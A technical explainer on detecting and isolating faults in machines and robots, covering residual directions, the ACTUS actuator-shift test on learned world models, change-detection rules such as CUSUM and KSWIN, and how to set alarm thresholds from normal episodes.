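The weak motor and the heavier load have identical rows because the acceleration depends only on force divided by mass, and losing 20% of the force has the same effect as adding 25% to the mass. No analysis of these two sensors' readings can tell the two faults apart, but a sensor that measured the motor's force could.

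The two sensor faults differ only at onset, and noise can easily hide a single error. After the onset, an engineer can tell that the sensors disagree but not which one is wrong.

*Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) calls this kind of table a fault signature matrix and states that one fault can be isolated from another if at least one residual reacts to the first but not the second. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) notes that a combination of faults can sometimes be recognised if its pattern differs from that of each individual fault. On the cart, lasting errors in all three comparisons would point to a sensor fault combined with either a weak motor or a heavy load.

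### Using the direction of the error

Noise makes it harder to use a table of which checks react to which faults, because each check must exceed its own threshold to count as a reaction. *Nonlinear Unknown Input and State Estimation Algorithm in Mobile Robots* (2018) gives the example of a robot whose left and right actuators each have a test score of 5. If the limits allow a 1% chance of a false alarm per test, the combined score of 10 exceeds its limit of 9.2, but neither single score reaches its limit of 6.6. The tests therefore detect an actuator fault but can't identify which actuator is faulty.

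In *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, Gustafsson (2005) treats the residuals as one vector instead of setting a separate threshold for each. He rescales the vector so that noise is equally strong in every direction, then uses a chi-square test on its length to decide whether to raise an alarm. Each known fault pushes the vector in a particular direction, so he diagnoses the fault whose direction is closest to the observed one. An engineer can also reject an alarm if the vector points far from the direction of every known fault.

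One of Gustafsson's examples is a motor with an angle sensor and a velocity sensor. The two possible faults are an offset in the input voltage and an offset in the velocity reading. With two successive sets of readings, the probability of confusing the faults was 0.5%. It rose to 5% with a cheaper velocity sensor whose noise had ten times the variance. Gustafsson notes that a longer window can compensate for the cheaper sensor, though this adds a short delay.

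In his simulation of an F-16 aircraft, two of the six faults, one in the forward-acceleration actuator and one in the forward-speed sensor, pushed the residuals in almost the same direction. His formula gave a 40% probability of mistaking one for the other. A constant offset in the altitude sensor had no effect on the residuals, because the aircraft had no other measurement of absolute height. With that fault present, alarms occurred at the false-alarm rate of 5%.

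Willsky measures the similarity of two faults by multiplying their expected errors step by step, weighting the products by the noise and adding them up. An engineer can calculate this before any fault occurs to decide whether the machine needs another sensor. Several faults together can also look like another one. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves that no fixed linear combination of the measurements and their rates of change can isolate a fault if its effect on them matches some combination of the other effects. The result applies to one state of the machine at a time, so a manoeuvre may separate faults that look the same in hover.

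### Finding an actuator shift with a learned model

Gustafsson and Willsky calculate each fault's direction from the machine's equations. An engineer can get similar directions from a learned model by changing the command slightly and recording how the prediction changes. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ACTUS, which uses a latent world model in this way to detect actuator shifts. The model's weights stay fixed after training.

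A planner also uses the same world model to choose the robot's commands. It tries many series of commands in the model, picks one that should reach the goal and executes the first block of five commands. ACTUS examines the error after each executed block, which Li and colleagues call a transition.

The method starts by assuming a family of possible shifts. A shift replaces each command *u* with *T*(*θ*)*u*, where *T* is a matrix and *θ* is a list of *K* numbers. For movement in a plane, *K* is 4. The four numbers describe a rotation, a change in strength common to both axes, a difference in strength between the axes, and a shear, which makes a command along one axis also cause movement along the other. Under a 10-degree rotation, a command to move straight ahead sends the robot 10 degrees off course. For movement in three dimensions, *K* is 6, with three rotations and three strengths.

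The next step is to calculate the Jacobian *J*ₜ, a table of derivatives with one column for each kind of shift. Each column gives the direction and distance that the predicted latent state would move under a small shift of that kind. If *r*ₜ is the difference between the observed latent state and the predicted one, then approximately:

*r*ₜ ≈ *J*ₜ*δ* + *ε*ₜ

Here *δ* is the unknown shift and *ε*ₜ is the model's own error. Before making this comparison, Li and colleagues correct for the shift that best explains the model's average error in normal operation. They then calculate the shift score *s*ₜ and the information *F*ₜ:

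*s*ₜ = *J*ₜᵀ Σₜ⁻¹ *r*ₜ  *F*ₜ = *J*ₜᵀ Σₜ⁻¹ *J*ₜ

Σₜ is the covariance of the model's errors in normal operation. The score keeps only the part of the error that a shift in the family could have caused. The information measures how clearly a shift would show in that transition. If the robot receives no command to move, a rotation has no effect, so the information about it is zero.

Suppose a latent state has only two numbers, the errors in both have a variance of 1, and one unit of rotation moves the prediction by (0.6, 0.8). Two units of rotation would produce an error of (1.2, 1.6), which has a score of 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2. An error of (1.6, −1.2) is equally large, but no small rotation could produce it, and its score is 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.

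ACTUS adds the scores over *n* transitions to get *S*, adds the information to get *F*, and combines them in the Rao statistic:

Λ = *S*ᵀ *F*⁻¹ *S* / *κ*

The test raises an alarm when Λ exceeds a limit from the chi-square distribution with *K* degrees of freedom. For *K* = 4 and a 5% false-alarm probability, the limit is 9.49.

The over-dispersion factor *κ* corrects for correlated errors, which make the summed score vary more in normal operation than *F* implies. Li and colleagues measure this extra variation in normal data and divide by it. A *κ* of 1 means that the errors behave like white noise, and a *κ* of 2 means that the variance of the score is twice as large.

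Control engineers have long used versions of this method. *A Kalman Filtering approach of improved precision for fault diagnosis* (2013) describes an earlier form, the local statistical approach, which differentiates the squared residual with respect to the model's parameters. ACTUS differentiates the prediction with respect to changes in the command, so it needs no physical parameters.

### Why the size of the error is a weak signal

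A shift in the family changes the score in proportion to the size of the shift, but changes the squared error in proportion to the square of that size, provided the model has no bias in that direction. For example, a shift that moves the prediction by 0.3 standard deviations adds 0.09 to the squared error. Halving the shift halves the change in the score, but reduces the increase in squared error to 0.0225.

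Bias in the model can make a fault harder to detect. Suppose the model's prediction is normally off by 0.5 standard deviations, and a rotation shifts the error by 0.3. If the shift is in the same direction as the bias, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.64. In the opposite direction, the error falls to 0.2 and its square to 0.04, so the fault makes the model look more accurate. Li and colleagues point out that the error can also fall when an actuator loses strength, because the robot moves less and the model tends to make smaller errors about smaller movements.

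Even after correcting for the bias, total error size includes noise from every direction in the latent state, which makes a small shift hard to detect. Suppose the latent state has 200 numbers and the engineer pools 40 transitions. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations adds 3.6 on average to the total squared error, which normally fluctuates by about 126. It adds the same 3.6 to the Rao statistic, which has four degrees of freedom and normally fluctuates by only about 2.8.

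### How much data a weak shift requires

Li and colleagues derive a law that predicts how well the Rao statistic will separate shifted windows from normal ones. It uses a single quantity:

*λ* = *n*‖*δ*‖² / *κ*

The shift norm ‖*δ*‖ is the typical distance, in standard deviations of the model's normal error, that the shift moves the prediction in one transition. If the errors are white and follow a bell curve, half its square is the KL divergence per transition. The predicted AUROC is then:

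AUROC ≈ Φ(*λ* / (2√(*K* + *λ*)))

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For *K* = 4, Li and colleagues give *λ* = 3.6 as the value needed for an AUROC of 0.75. The approximate formula gives 0.74 for the same *λ*. If the shift norm is 0.3, the engineer needs 3.6 / 0.3² = 40 transitions at *κ* = 1 and 80 at *κ* = 2.

An AUROC of 0.75 is too low for a dependable alarm. With a 5% false-alarm probability per window, the Rao test would detect only about 28% of shifted windows at *λ* = 3.6. Detecting 80% requires a *λ* of about 12. The table gives the number of transitions needed to reach each of these *λ* values when *K* = 4.

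| Shift norm | *κ* | AUROC of 0.75 | 80% detected, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 40 | about 130 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 80 | about 270 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 160 | about 530 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 320 | about 1,060 |

Halving the shift quadruples the data required, and doubling *κ* doubles it. Each episode in Li and colleagues' experiments lasts 12 transitions, so a single robot would need 11 episodes for the easiest case in the last column. They instead pool 50 episodes that share the same actuator shift, which gives 50 transitions after the first block.

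### Results on simulated shifts

Li and colleagues tested the law on 254 simulated shifts in three tasks: pushing a T-shaped block (PushT), moving between two rooms (TwoRoom) and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). The shifts included rotations of up to 45 degrees and strengths from 0.5 to 1.25 times normal. With windows of 20 transitions, the measured AUROC differed by at most 0.05 from the law and by at most 0.04 from predictions that used only normal data. An engineer could therefore estimate, before any fault occurs, how small a shift the monitor can detect. However, all 254 shifts belonged to the family that ACTUS assumes, so the test doesn't show how ACTUS handles other faults.

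Across these shifts, the shift score's AUROC was up to 0.38 higher than that of total error size, whose AUROC was close to chance on the weakest shifts. The shift score beat the best alternative by 0.04 to 0.21 in every setting except those where all methods were almost perfect. The alternatives included the chi-square test on the mean error and detectors trained on labelled examples of shifts. Even detectors trained on the test shifts themselves matched the shift score only when the shifts were strong.

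For continuous monitoring, Li and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio rule, which also searches for the most likely time of onset. They predicted that it would raise an alarm once the accumulated evidence reached a threshold *h*. If each transition provides the same information, the expected delay is:

delay ≈ *κh* / ‖*δ*‖² transitions

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the predicted and measured delays had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 in every task, so the theory ranked the shifts almost correctly from fastest to slowest to detect. Rank correlation doesn't measure how close the predicted delays were to the measured ones.

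ACTUS also estimates *δ* and reports the kind of shift that contributes most. In tests with mixtures of two kinds, it correctly identified the larger one in 22 of 24 cases on PushT, 22 of 24 on TwoRoom and 15 of 16 on Cube. Rotation and shear are the easiest to confuse because they move the prediction in nearly the same direction, like the two faults on Gustafsson's F-16.

The score may not respond at all to a shift outside the family. ACTUS therefore also measures the part of the error that the family can't explain, but this too depends on error size, so it may miss weak faults. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) uses recent data to estimate how strongly each actuator affects the sensors and looks for changes from a healthy machine, so it doesn't need a list of command distortions. It divides each change by its uncertainty, so a change counts for less when its estimate is less precise, and then compares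 the result with the highest scores from healthy recordings.

Li and colleagues repeated the PushT and Cube experiments with DINO-WM, a world model with a different kind of latent state. All 113 shifts raised an alarm, 104 of them after the first block, and none of the held-out groups of normal episodes did. These fast alarms again relied on pooling 50 episodes. Li and colleagues will release the supplement, which contains the proofs and calibration details, only after the paper is accepted, so outside researchers can't yet check how *κ* was fitted.

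### Variation between sessions and the robot arm

Pooling more episodes can't make every shift detectable. Lou and colleagues warned in 1983 that a detector designed to amplify the effects of faults will also amplify any model error that resembles a fault. In ACTUS, part of the model's error can stay constant throughout a recording session, perhaps because the camera or lighting differs slightly from the previous session. If that error looks like a rotation, the same false rotation will appear in every episode of the session.

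Suppose the false rotation typically varies by 2 degrees from session to session. Averaging 1,000 episodes from one session removes almost all the random noise but not the false rotation, so a true rotation of 1 degree cannot be detected. In the law, *n* grows with the number of pooled episodes, but *κ* grows too, and *λ* eventually stops rising. Li and colleagues prove that a shift smaller than the variation between sessions cannot be detected from one session, however many episodes it contains.

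The remedy is to record normal operation in the same session and measure shifts relative to it. This works only if the engineer knows that the machine was healthy at the start. If the fault was already present, it becomes part of the reference.

Li and colleagues used such references when they tested ACTUS on a real SO-101 robot arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. They trained a world model for each camera on the arm's own data. Across 13 shifts introduced in software, predicted and measured AUROC had a correlation of 0.84.

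The arm's base joint was then offset by 10 degrees in a way its joint sensors could not register. From the wrist camera's images, ACTUS estimated a rotation of 10.1 degrees. The offset made the arm miss its normal end point by 36 to 38 mm. After ACTUS corrected the commands, the arm missed by 3.0 to 5.5 mm, about as much as its end point varied when it repeated a normal reach (3.2 to 5.1 mm). In a further test with three random shifts, kept sealed until the session, corrections based on ACTUS's estimates achieved 92–94% of the improvement possible with the true shift.

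### Correcting the commands before an alarm

In the simulated tasks, ACTUS corrected commands only after an alarm. It replaced each planned command with one that the estimated shift would turn into the intended movement. On PushT, the shifts reduced the success rate by 22.3 percentage points and the correction recovered 21.2 of them. On Cube, it recovered 5.4 of 14.2 points. Part of the remaining loss on Cube arose because commands have a maximum strength, so a robot can't always compensate for a weakened actuator by commanding a larger movement.

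Waiting reduces performance somewhat. When Li and colleagues delayed the correction on Cube from the first block to the fourth, the success rate fell from 43.2% to 41.0%. Correcting without waiting for an alarm gained less than one point when a shift was present, but it reduced success in normal operation on Cube by 7.5 points, because the estimate was never exactly zero and ACTUS corrected for shifts that did not exist.

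## Rules for raising an alarm

An alarm rule determines at every step whether to raise an alarm, based on the anomaly scores. The simplest rule uses only the latest score. Others combine it with earlier scores to detect weaker shifts.

This section compares the main rules using one example, in which a monitor receives 10 readings a second. In normal operation, the model's prediction errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The engineer accepts one false alarm a day, which is an average run length (ARL) of 864,000 readings. Then a fault raises the mean error by one standard deviation. A delay of 1 means that the alarm comes at the first shifted reading.

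### Single readings, runs and averages

The oldest rule is the Shewhart chart, which comes from factory quality control and raises an alarm when a single reading passes a limit. One false alarm a day means that a normal reading has a 1 in 864,000 chance of passing the limit, which puts the limit 4.72 standard deviations above the mean. After the shift, the limit is still 3.72 standard deviations above the new mean, and only about one reading in 10,000 passes it. The mean delay is therefore about 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, attribute such delays to "information loss", since the chart ignores every earlier reading.

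A second rule waits for several high readings in a row. If it requires three, the limit can fall to 2.31 for the same ARL, and the mean delay drops to about 1,260 steps, or two minutes. With ten in a row, the limit is 0.63 and the delay is about 230 steps. However, the ten-reading rule always needs at least ten readings to react, and a single low reading restarts the count. It also ignores how far each reading exceeds the limit, so an error of 7 counts the same as an error of 0.7.

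A moving average takes the size of each reading into account. The average of 30 normal readings has a standard deviation of only 0.18, so a limit of 0.86 gives at most one false alarm a day. After the shift, each new reading replaces a normal one and raises the average by about 1/30, so the average passes 0.86 after about 26 steps, which takes 2.6 seconds instead of 17 minutes.

The weakness of the moving average is its fixed window. If the shift is only half a standard deviation, the average levels off near 0.5 and passes the limit only when noise pushes it over. If the shift is five standard deviations, the average still takes five or six readings to pass the limit, although the first reading would usually have been enough to detect the shift. The window also retains readings from before the shift. If these were very low, the average starts far below zero and takes longer to reach the limit.

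### Deriving CUSUM

CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, chooses its own window at every step. It starts from the log-likelihood ratio, the evidence for a shift in one reading *x*:

ℓ(*x*) = log [*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)]

Here *f*₀ is the distribution of the errors in normal operation and *f*₁ their distribution after the shift. If both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and the shift raises the mean from 0 to *θ*, then:

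ℓ(*x*) = *θx* − *θ*²/2

For a shift of 1, the evidence is *x* − 0.5, so readings above 0.5 count towards a shift and those below 0.5 count against it. The average evidence per step is −0.5 in normal operation and +0.5 after the shift.

If the engineer knew that a shift could only have begun at step *k*, the total evidence for it would be the sum of ℓ from step *k* to the present. The onset is unknown, so CUSUM uses the value of *k* that gives the largest sum:

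*W*ₙ = maxₖ [ℓ(*x*ₖ) + … + ℓ(*x*ₙ)], or 0 if every sum is negative

No search is necessary. If the best sum so far is positive, it pays to keep it and add the new reading. If the sum has turned negative, it would only reduce the evidence from later readings, so it is better to start again from zero. This gives the recursion:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓ(*x*ₙ)), starting from *W*₀ = 0

The alarm comes when *W* reaches the threshold *h*. In this invented series, the shift begins at step 5 and *h* is 4:

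| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Evidence | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| *W* | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at step 9, although the largest single error is only 2.1. Its last reset was at step 2, so it places the start of the shift at step 3, two steps too early.

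CUSUM is closely related to Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. Wald's test adds up the same log-likelihood ratios until the sum leaves an interval, then accepts one of two hypotheses (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). CUSUM in effect repeats this test with the lower limit at zero, restarting each time the test accepts the hypothesis of normal operation.

The same derivation works for other kinds of shift. If a sensor becomes noisier and the standard deviation of its errors doubles, the evidence is 0.375*x*² − 0.69, so large errors of either sign count towards a shift. When the distribution of an anomaly score after a shift is unknown, engineers often subtract a constant from each score and add up the results. The constant is halfway between the score's normal mean and the smallest raised mean worth detecting. This sum has the same form as the one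 in the bell-curve rule, but it is not a log-likelihood ratio, so the guarantee in the next section does not apply.

### Why the average run length is at least *e*ʰ

The guarantee for false alarms follows from a fair game. At each step in normal operation, a new gambler arrives with one euro and bets it that a shift has begun. Each reading multiplies every gambler's money by *f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*), and they all bet everything again at the next step. Weighting this ratio by *f*₀ gives *f*₁, whose probabilities add up to 1, so in normal operation the ratio averages exactly 1 and no gambler gains or loses on average.

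After *n* steps the gamblers have brought in *n* euros, and because the game is fair, their total holdings also average *n* euros. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, call this total the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and use the fact that its average grows by 1 per step to bound the ARL. At a CUSUM alarm, the gambler who arrived at the most likely onset holds *e*ᵂ euros, so the gamblers together hold at least *e*ʰ. The game stays fair if it stops at the alarm, so they must have brought in at least *e*ʰ euros on average by then. Since they bring in one euro per step, the average number of steps before the alarm is also at least *e*ʰ.

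To guarantee an ARL of at least 864,000, the engineer sets *h* to ln 864,000, or 13.7. This bound is conservative because it leaves out the other gamblers' money and any overshoot of *h* by *W*. For a shift of 1, a standard approximation gives a true ARL of about 5.5 million steps, or six days, at this threshold. A threshold of 11.8 would give one false alarm a day.

The bound is much looser for weak shifts. Xie and colleagues simulate the same weak shift as Veeravalli and Banerjee, a rise of 0.1 in the mean at step 500. With *h* set to 1, CUSUM raised a false alarm at step 112. The bound guarantees an ARL of only 2.7 steps at that threshold, but the true ARL is about 190.

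### Why the delay is about *h* divided by the KL divergence

After the shift, *W* rises on average by the KL divergence at each step. Wald's identity states that the average sum at a stopping time equals the average step size times the average number of steps. The sum at the alarm is about *h*, so:

delay ≈ *h* / KL

Veeravalli and Banerjee explain why this is also the worst case. The CUSUM statistic *W* never falls below zero, and if it is already positive when the shift begins, it has less far to rise before raising an alarm. The mean delay is therefore longest when *W* is zero at the start of the shift. The moving average has no such lower limit, so very low readings before the shift can delay its alarm further.

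For a shift of one standard deviation, the KL divergence is 0.5, so the delay is 13.7/0.5, or about 27 steps. The less conservative threshold of 11.8 shortens the delay to about 24 steps. The table compares the rules at one false alarm a day, with CUSUM designed for the shift in each column.

| Rule | Limit | Mean delay, shift of 1 | Mean delay, shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 4.72 | about 10,000 | 1.6 |
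| Three in a row | 2.31 | about 1,260 | 3.0 |
| Ten in a row | 0.63 | about 230 | 10 |
| Average of 30 | 0.86 | about 26 | 5 to 6 |
| CUSUM | 13.7 | about 27 | 1.6 |

A moving average can match CUSUM for one size of shift if the engineer happens to choose the right window. For a shift of five standard deviations, CUSUM has no practical advantage over the single-step threshold, because most of the shifted readings exceed 4.72 on their own and adding them up gains little. The KL divergence is then 12.5 and the formula gives a delay of 1.1 steps. This is too short, because one reading often falls just below *h* and the monitor needs another. The formula is accurate only when the alarm takes many steps.

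Dividing *h* by the KL divergence estimates only the mean delay, and single delays vary widely. In the simulated shift of 0.1, CUSUM with *h* at 2 raised the alarm after 60 steps. The KL divergence is 0.005, so the formula gives a mean of 400 steps. The true mean is about 250, because resets shorten the delay noticeably when *h* is low, and the delay in this run was shorter still by chance.

Combining the two results gives the price of fewer false alarms:

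delay ≈ log(ARL) / KL

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the ARL. Reducing false alarms from one a day to one a year requires raising *h* from 13.7 to 19.6, which increases the delay for a shift of 1 from 27 steps to 39, or by 1.2 seconds. With the single-step threshold, the same reduction requires raising the limit from 4.72 to 5.81, which increases the mean delay from 17 minutes to about 36 hours. An engineer who can quantify the harm from each false alarm and each second of delay can use this relation to choose *h*.

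### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

The formula gives CUSUM's mean delay, but another rule might be faster. Comparing rules requires a definition of delay that doesn't depend on when the shift occurs. Gary Lorden proposed one in 1971. For each rule, he took the mean delay under the onset time and earlier readings that make it longest. He then asked which rule minimises this worst-case delay among all rules with at least a given ARL.

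Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest possible delay approaches 1 as the required ARL grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion at every required ARL, provided that *h* gives exactly that ARL.

Both proofs assume that the readings are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the shift, and that they switch abruptly to another known distribution and stay there. Prediction errors rarely meet all these conditions. The distribution after a fault is usually unknown, some faults, such as bearing wear, develop gradually, and correlated errors make CUSUM count partly repeated evidence as new.

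Polunchenko and Tartakovsky consider the criterion too pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible readings before the shift. They prefer Pollak's version, which averages over those readings and assumes only that no false alarm has occurred yet. CUSUM is also asymptotically optimal by Pollak's criterion, but the exactly optimal rule was still unknown in 2011.

The best rule depends on the goal. Xie and colleagues report that the Shewhart chart is optimal for maximising the chance of an alarm at the first shifted reading. If a monitor restarts after each false alarm and may raise many of them before a real shift arrives, the Shiryaev–Roberts rule has the shortest mean delay. It raises an alarm when the gamblers' total money passes a limit.

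Polunchenko and Tartakovsky accept the ARL as a fair summary of false alarms when the time to a false alarm follows a geometric distribution, meaning that the risk is the same at every step. The popular rules come close to this when readings are independent and the ARL is large. Under these conditions, an ARL of one day means the chance of a false alarm is about 4% in any given hour and 63% in any given day. For dependent readings, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky suggest limiting the highest probability of a false alarm within any window of a chosen length, because the risk could be much greater in some periods even when the ARL is large.

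### When the size of the shift is unknown

Overestimating the shift is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the evidence in a CUSUM designed for a shift of *θ* is positive on average only if the true shift is larger than *θ*/2. Suppose the engineer designs it for a shift of 1 and sets *h* to 13.7. Detecting a shift of 5 then takes about 3.6 steps, instead of 1.6 with a CUSUM designed for that shift, which hardly matters. Detecting a shift of 0.5 takes about 220 steps, twice as long as with the right design, and detecting a shift of 0.25 takes about 13,000 steps instead of roughly 440.

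An easy remedy is to run several CUSUMs side by side, each tuned to a different shift, for example 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. To keep the guaranteed ARL with four of them, the engineer adds log 4, or about 1.4, to each threshold. This delays detection of a shift of 1 by about three steps. A pair of CUSUMs can cover upward and downward shifts in the same way.

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) instead estimates the size from the data. For each possible onset, it finds the size of shift that explains the readings best, then takes the onset with the most evidence. For a change in the mean of a bell curve, the evidence in the last *m* readings with sum *S* is:

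*S*² / (2*m*)

The GLR gets 12.5 units from 25 readings that average 1, the same as a CUSUM designed for a shift of 1. It gets 18 units from four readings that average 3, while that CUSUM gets only 10. The GLR adapts to shifts of any size, but it needs a higher threshold because it estimates the shift from the same readings it uses as evidence, and some shift will always fit the noise.

The GLR's computation time also grows, because it has no simple recursion. After a day at 10 readings a second, it has 864,000 possible onsets to check at each step. The usual solution is to check only onsets within a recent window. The window must be at least as long as the expected delay, or the evidence for a weak shift will drop out before it reaches the threshold.

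*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) proposes window-limited CUSUM, which needs less computation. This method estimates the shift from the previous *w* readings, inserts the estimate into the formula for ℓ, and updates the ordinary CUSUM with the new reading. Because the estimate never includes the reading being scored, the ARL is still at least *e*ʰ.

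Estimating the size of the shift from a window of *w* readings lengthens the delay. Estimation error reduces the average evidence per step by about 1/(2*w*) when the engineer has to estimate only one mean. With a shift of 1 and a window of six readings, the average falls from 0.5 to about 0.42. In the worst case the monitor also has to wait six steps for a window of shifted readings. The total delay is roughly 6 + 13.7/0.42, or 39 steps, compared with 27 when the size is known. A very short window can fail completely. For a shift of 0.5, the estimation error from four readings cancels about as much evidence as the shift supplies.

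Xie, Moustakides and Xie prove that these losses become negligible as the ARL grows, if the window also grows but more slowly than log(ARL). Their proof requires the set of possible shifts to exclude normal operation. In their bell-curve example, they meet this requirement by considering only shifts of at least 0.5, so the engineer still has to choose the smallest shift worth detecting.

### When normal operation is only partly known

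All these rules need the exact distribution of the errors in normal operation. An engineer may know much less, perhaps only that a score lies between 0 and 1 and that its mean in normal operation is at most *m*. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, study this case. They require the ARL to be at least a given value for every distribution that meets these conditions.

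They first prove a limit that no rule can beat. As the required ARL grows, the delay can't be much shorter than:

log(ARL) / KLᵢₙf

KLᵢₙf is the KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the possible pre-shift distribution that is hardest to distinguish from it. It replaces the ordinary KL divergence because the rule must also work if that pre-shift distribution is the true one.

They then construct a rule that reaches the limit. It replaces the likelihood ratio with a bet on a high score:

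*L*(*x*) = 1 + *λ*(*x*/*m* − 1), with *λ* between 0 and 1

If *m* is 0.2 and *λ* is 0.5, a score of 0.5 multiplies the gambler's money by 1.75 and a score of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.75. The average multiplier is at most 1 for any distribution with a mean of at most *m*, so the gamblers can't profit on average in normal operation. The best *λ* depends on the shift, which is unknown, so Ram and Ramdas run a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for each of many values of *λ* and raise an alarm when a weighted sum of these statistics reaches the required ARL.

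They also show that a rise of Δ in the mean gives a KLᵢₙf of at least 2Δ². A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore gives at least 0.08 units per step, which suggests a delay of no more than about 170 steps at one false alarm a day. At a finite ARL the delay will be somewhat longer, because the rule divides its initial money among many values of *λ*. The result is purely theoretical and still assumes independent readings, but it does not require knowing the shape of the error distribution.

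### Page–Hinkley, ADWIN and KSWIN

Software for data streams often includes three other rules that work directly on prediction errors. One of them, Page–Hinkley, is a form of CUSUM that estimates the normal mean as it runs. It subtracts the running mean and a small tolerance from each error, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its lowest value so far. Because the running mean includes the latest errors, a slow drift can raise the mean along with the errors and go undetected.

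ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent errors and tries many points at which to split it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing, which helps ADWIN detect weak shifts.

KSWIN compares the distribution of the latest *m* errors with that of a sample of earlier ones. For each possible level, it calculates the share of each set that falls below that level. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two shares exceeds √(−log *α* / *m*), where *α* sets the sensitivity. Because it compares whole distributions, KSWIN can detect a change in the spread of the errors even if their average stays the same.

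### Delay and early alarms in a multi-agent study

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests KSWIN on the total reward that a team of agents earns in each training episode, rather than on prediction errors. One agent sees the colour of a goal and sends a message to the other, which reads it and moves. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers changed the colours of the landmarks.

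Their detector, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), averages the rewards of the last *w* episodes. It then squares the change from each average to the next, smooths the squares and passes the result to KSWIN. The smoothing setting *β* is the weight of the newest square, so a smaller *β* means more smoothing. The table gives averages over three training runs. Its last column is the number of episodes before the shift (20,000) divided by the number of alarms in them.

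| Detector | Delay (episodes) | Alarms before the shift | Episodes per early alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPR, *w* = 8, *β* = 0.67 | 262 | 8.3 | about 2,400 |
| PPR, *w* = 8, *β* = 0.5 | 142 | 44.3 | about 450 |
| PPR, *w* = 8, *β* = 1 | never detected | 0 | – |
| PPR, *w* = 5, *β* = 0.67 | 674 | 21.3 | about 940 |
| PPR, *w* = 10, *β* = 0.67 | 1,100 | 8.3 | about 2,400 |
| KSWIN on the average of 8 | 52 | 300 | about 67 |

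Lowering the smoothing setting *β* from 0.67 to 0.5 nearly halved the delay but produced five times as many alarms before the shift. The window showed no such trade-off. Compared with *w* = 8, *w* = 5 had a longer delay and more early alarms, and *w* = 10 had a longer delay without fewer early alarms. These differences may be partly due to chance, because each setting had only three runs and the delays varied by hundreds of episodes.

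The shortest delay in the table, 52 episodes, is the weakest evidence of detection. Frequent false alarms probably explain it, as with the RIQN detector, since alarms came once every 67 episodes. PPR with *w* = 8 and *β* = 0.67 detected the shift about nine times sooner than expected from its rate of early alarms alone. Changes in the rewards as the agents learned may also have caused some of the early alarms.

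Smoothing probably caused many of the other alarms. With the study's settings, KSWIN compares the latest ten values with earlier ones and requires a gap of 0.92 between their distributions, so the two groups can barely overlap. Ten independent values would almost never differ this much by chance, and KSWIN raised at most one early alarm per run on the raw rewards. But neighbouring moving averages share most of their episodes, so ten of them can easily all lie above or all lie below the earlier values.

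## Setting the threshold from normal operation

CUSUM's guaranteed average run length of *e*ʰ holds only if the errors are independent and the engineer knows their distribution in normal operation. Neither condition is safe to assume for a learned model. The engineer can instead run the monitor on recordings of normal operation and choose a threshold that rarely produces an alarm on them.

### Running the complete rule on held-out episodes

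The recordings must come from episodes that the model did not see in training. A model usually predicts its training data better than new data, so a threshold based on training errors would be too low. The engineer splits the held-out episodes into a calibration set for setting the threshold and a test set for checking it.

The engineer then runs the complete alarm rule, including any smoothing and resets, on each calibration episode and records the statistic's highest value. A limit set for single errors can't replace this step, because it doesn't show how high a sum or moving average of those errors will climb. An episode causes a false alarm if its highest value reaches the threshold, so the list of highest values gives the number of false alarms at any threshold.

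The last step is to fix the threshold and run the monitor on the test set, because reusing the calibration data would make the monitor look better than it is. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a false-alarm test that drew its normal data from the same 500 scores the monitor used as its reference. The paper acknowledges that this test doesn't cover independent inputs or scores outside the range already observed.

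### A threshold from 99 episodes

Conformal prediction methods derive guarantees from ranks, without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose the engineer takes the highest score from each of 99 normal episodes and sorts them. These scores leave 100 gaps in which a new score could fall, counting the ones below the lowest and above the highest. If the next episode is also normal, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the gaps. Five gaps lie above the 95th smallest score, so a threshold there gives a false alarm in 5% of normal episodes. In general, a threshold at the *k*-th smallest of *n* scores gives a false alarm rate of (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1).

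The argument requires the episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It allows any amount of correlation within an episode, because each episode contributes only one score. The monitor can raise the alarm as soon as the statistic reaches the threshold, without waiting for the episode to end.

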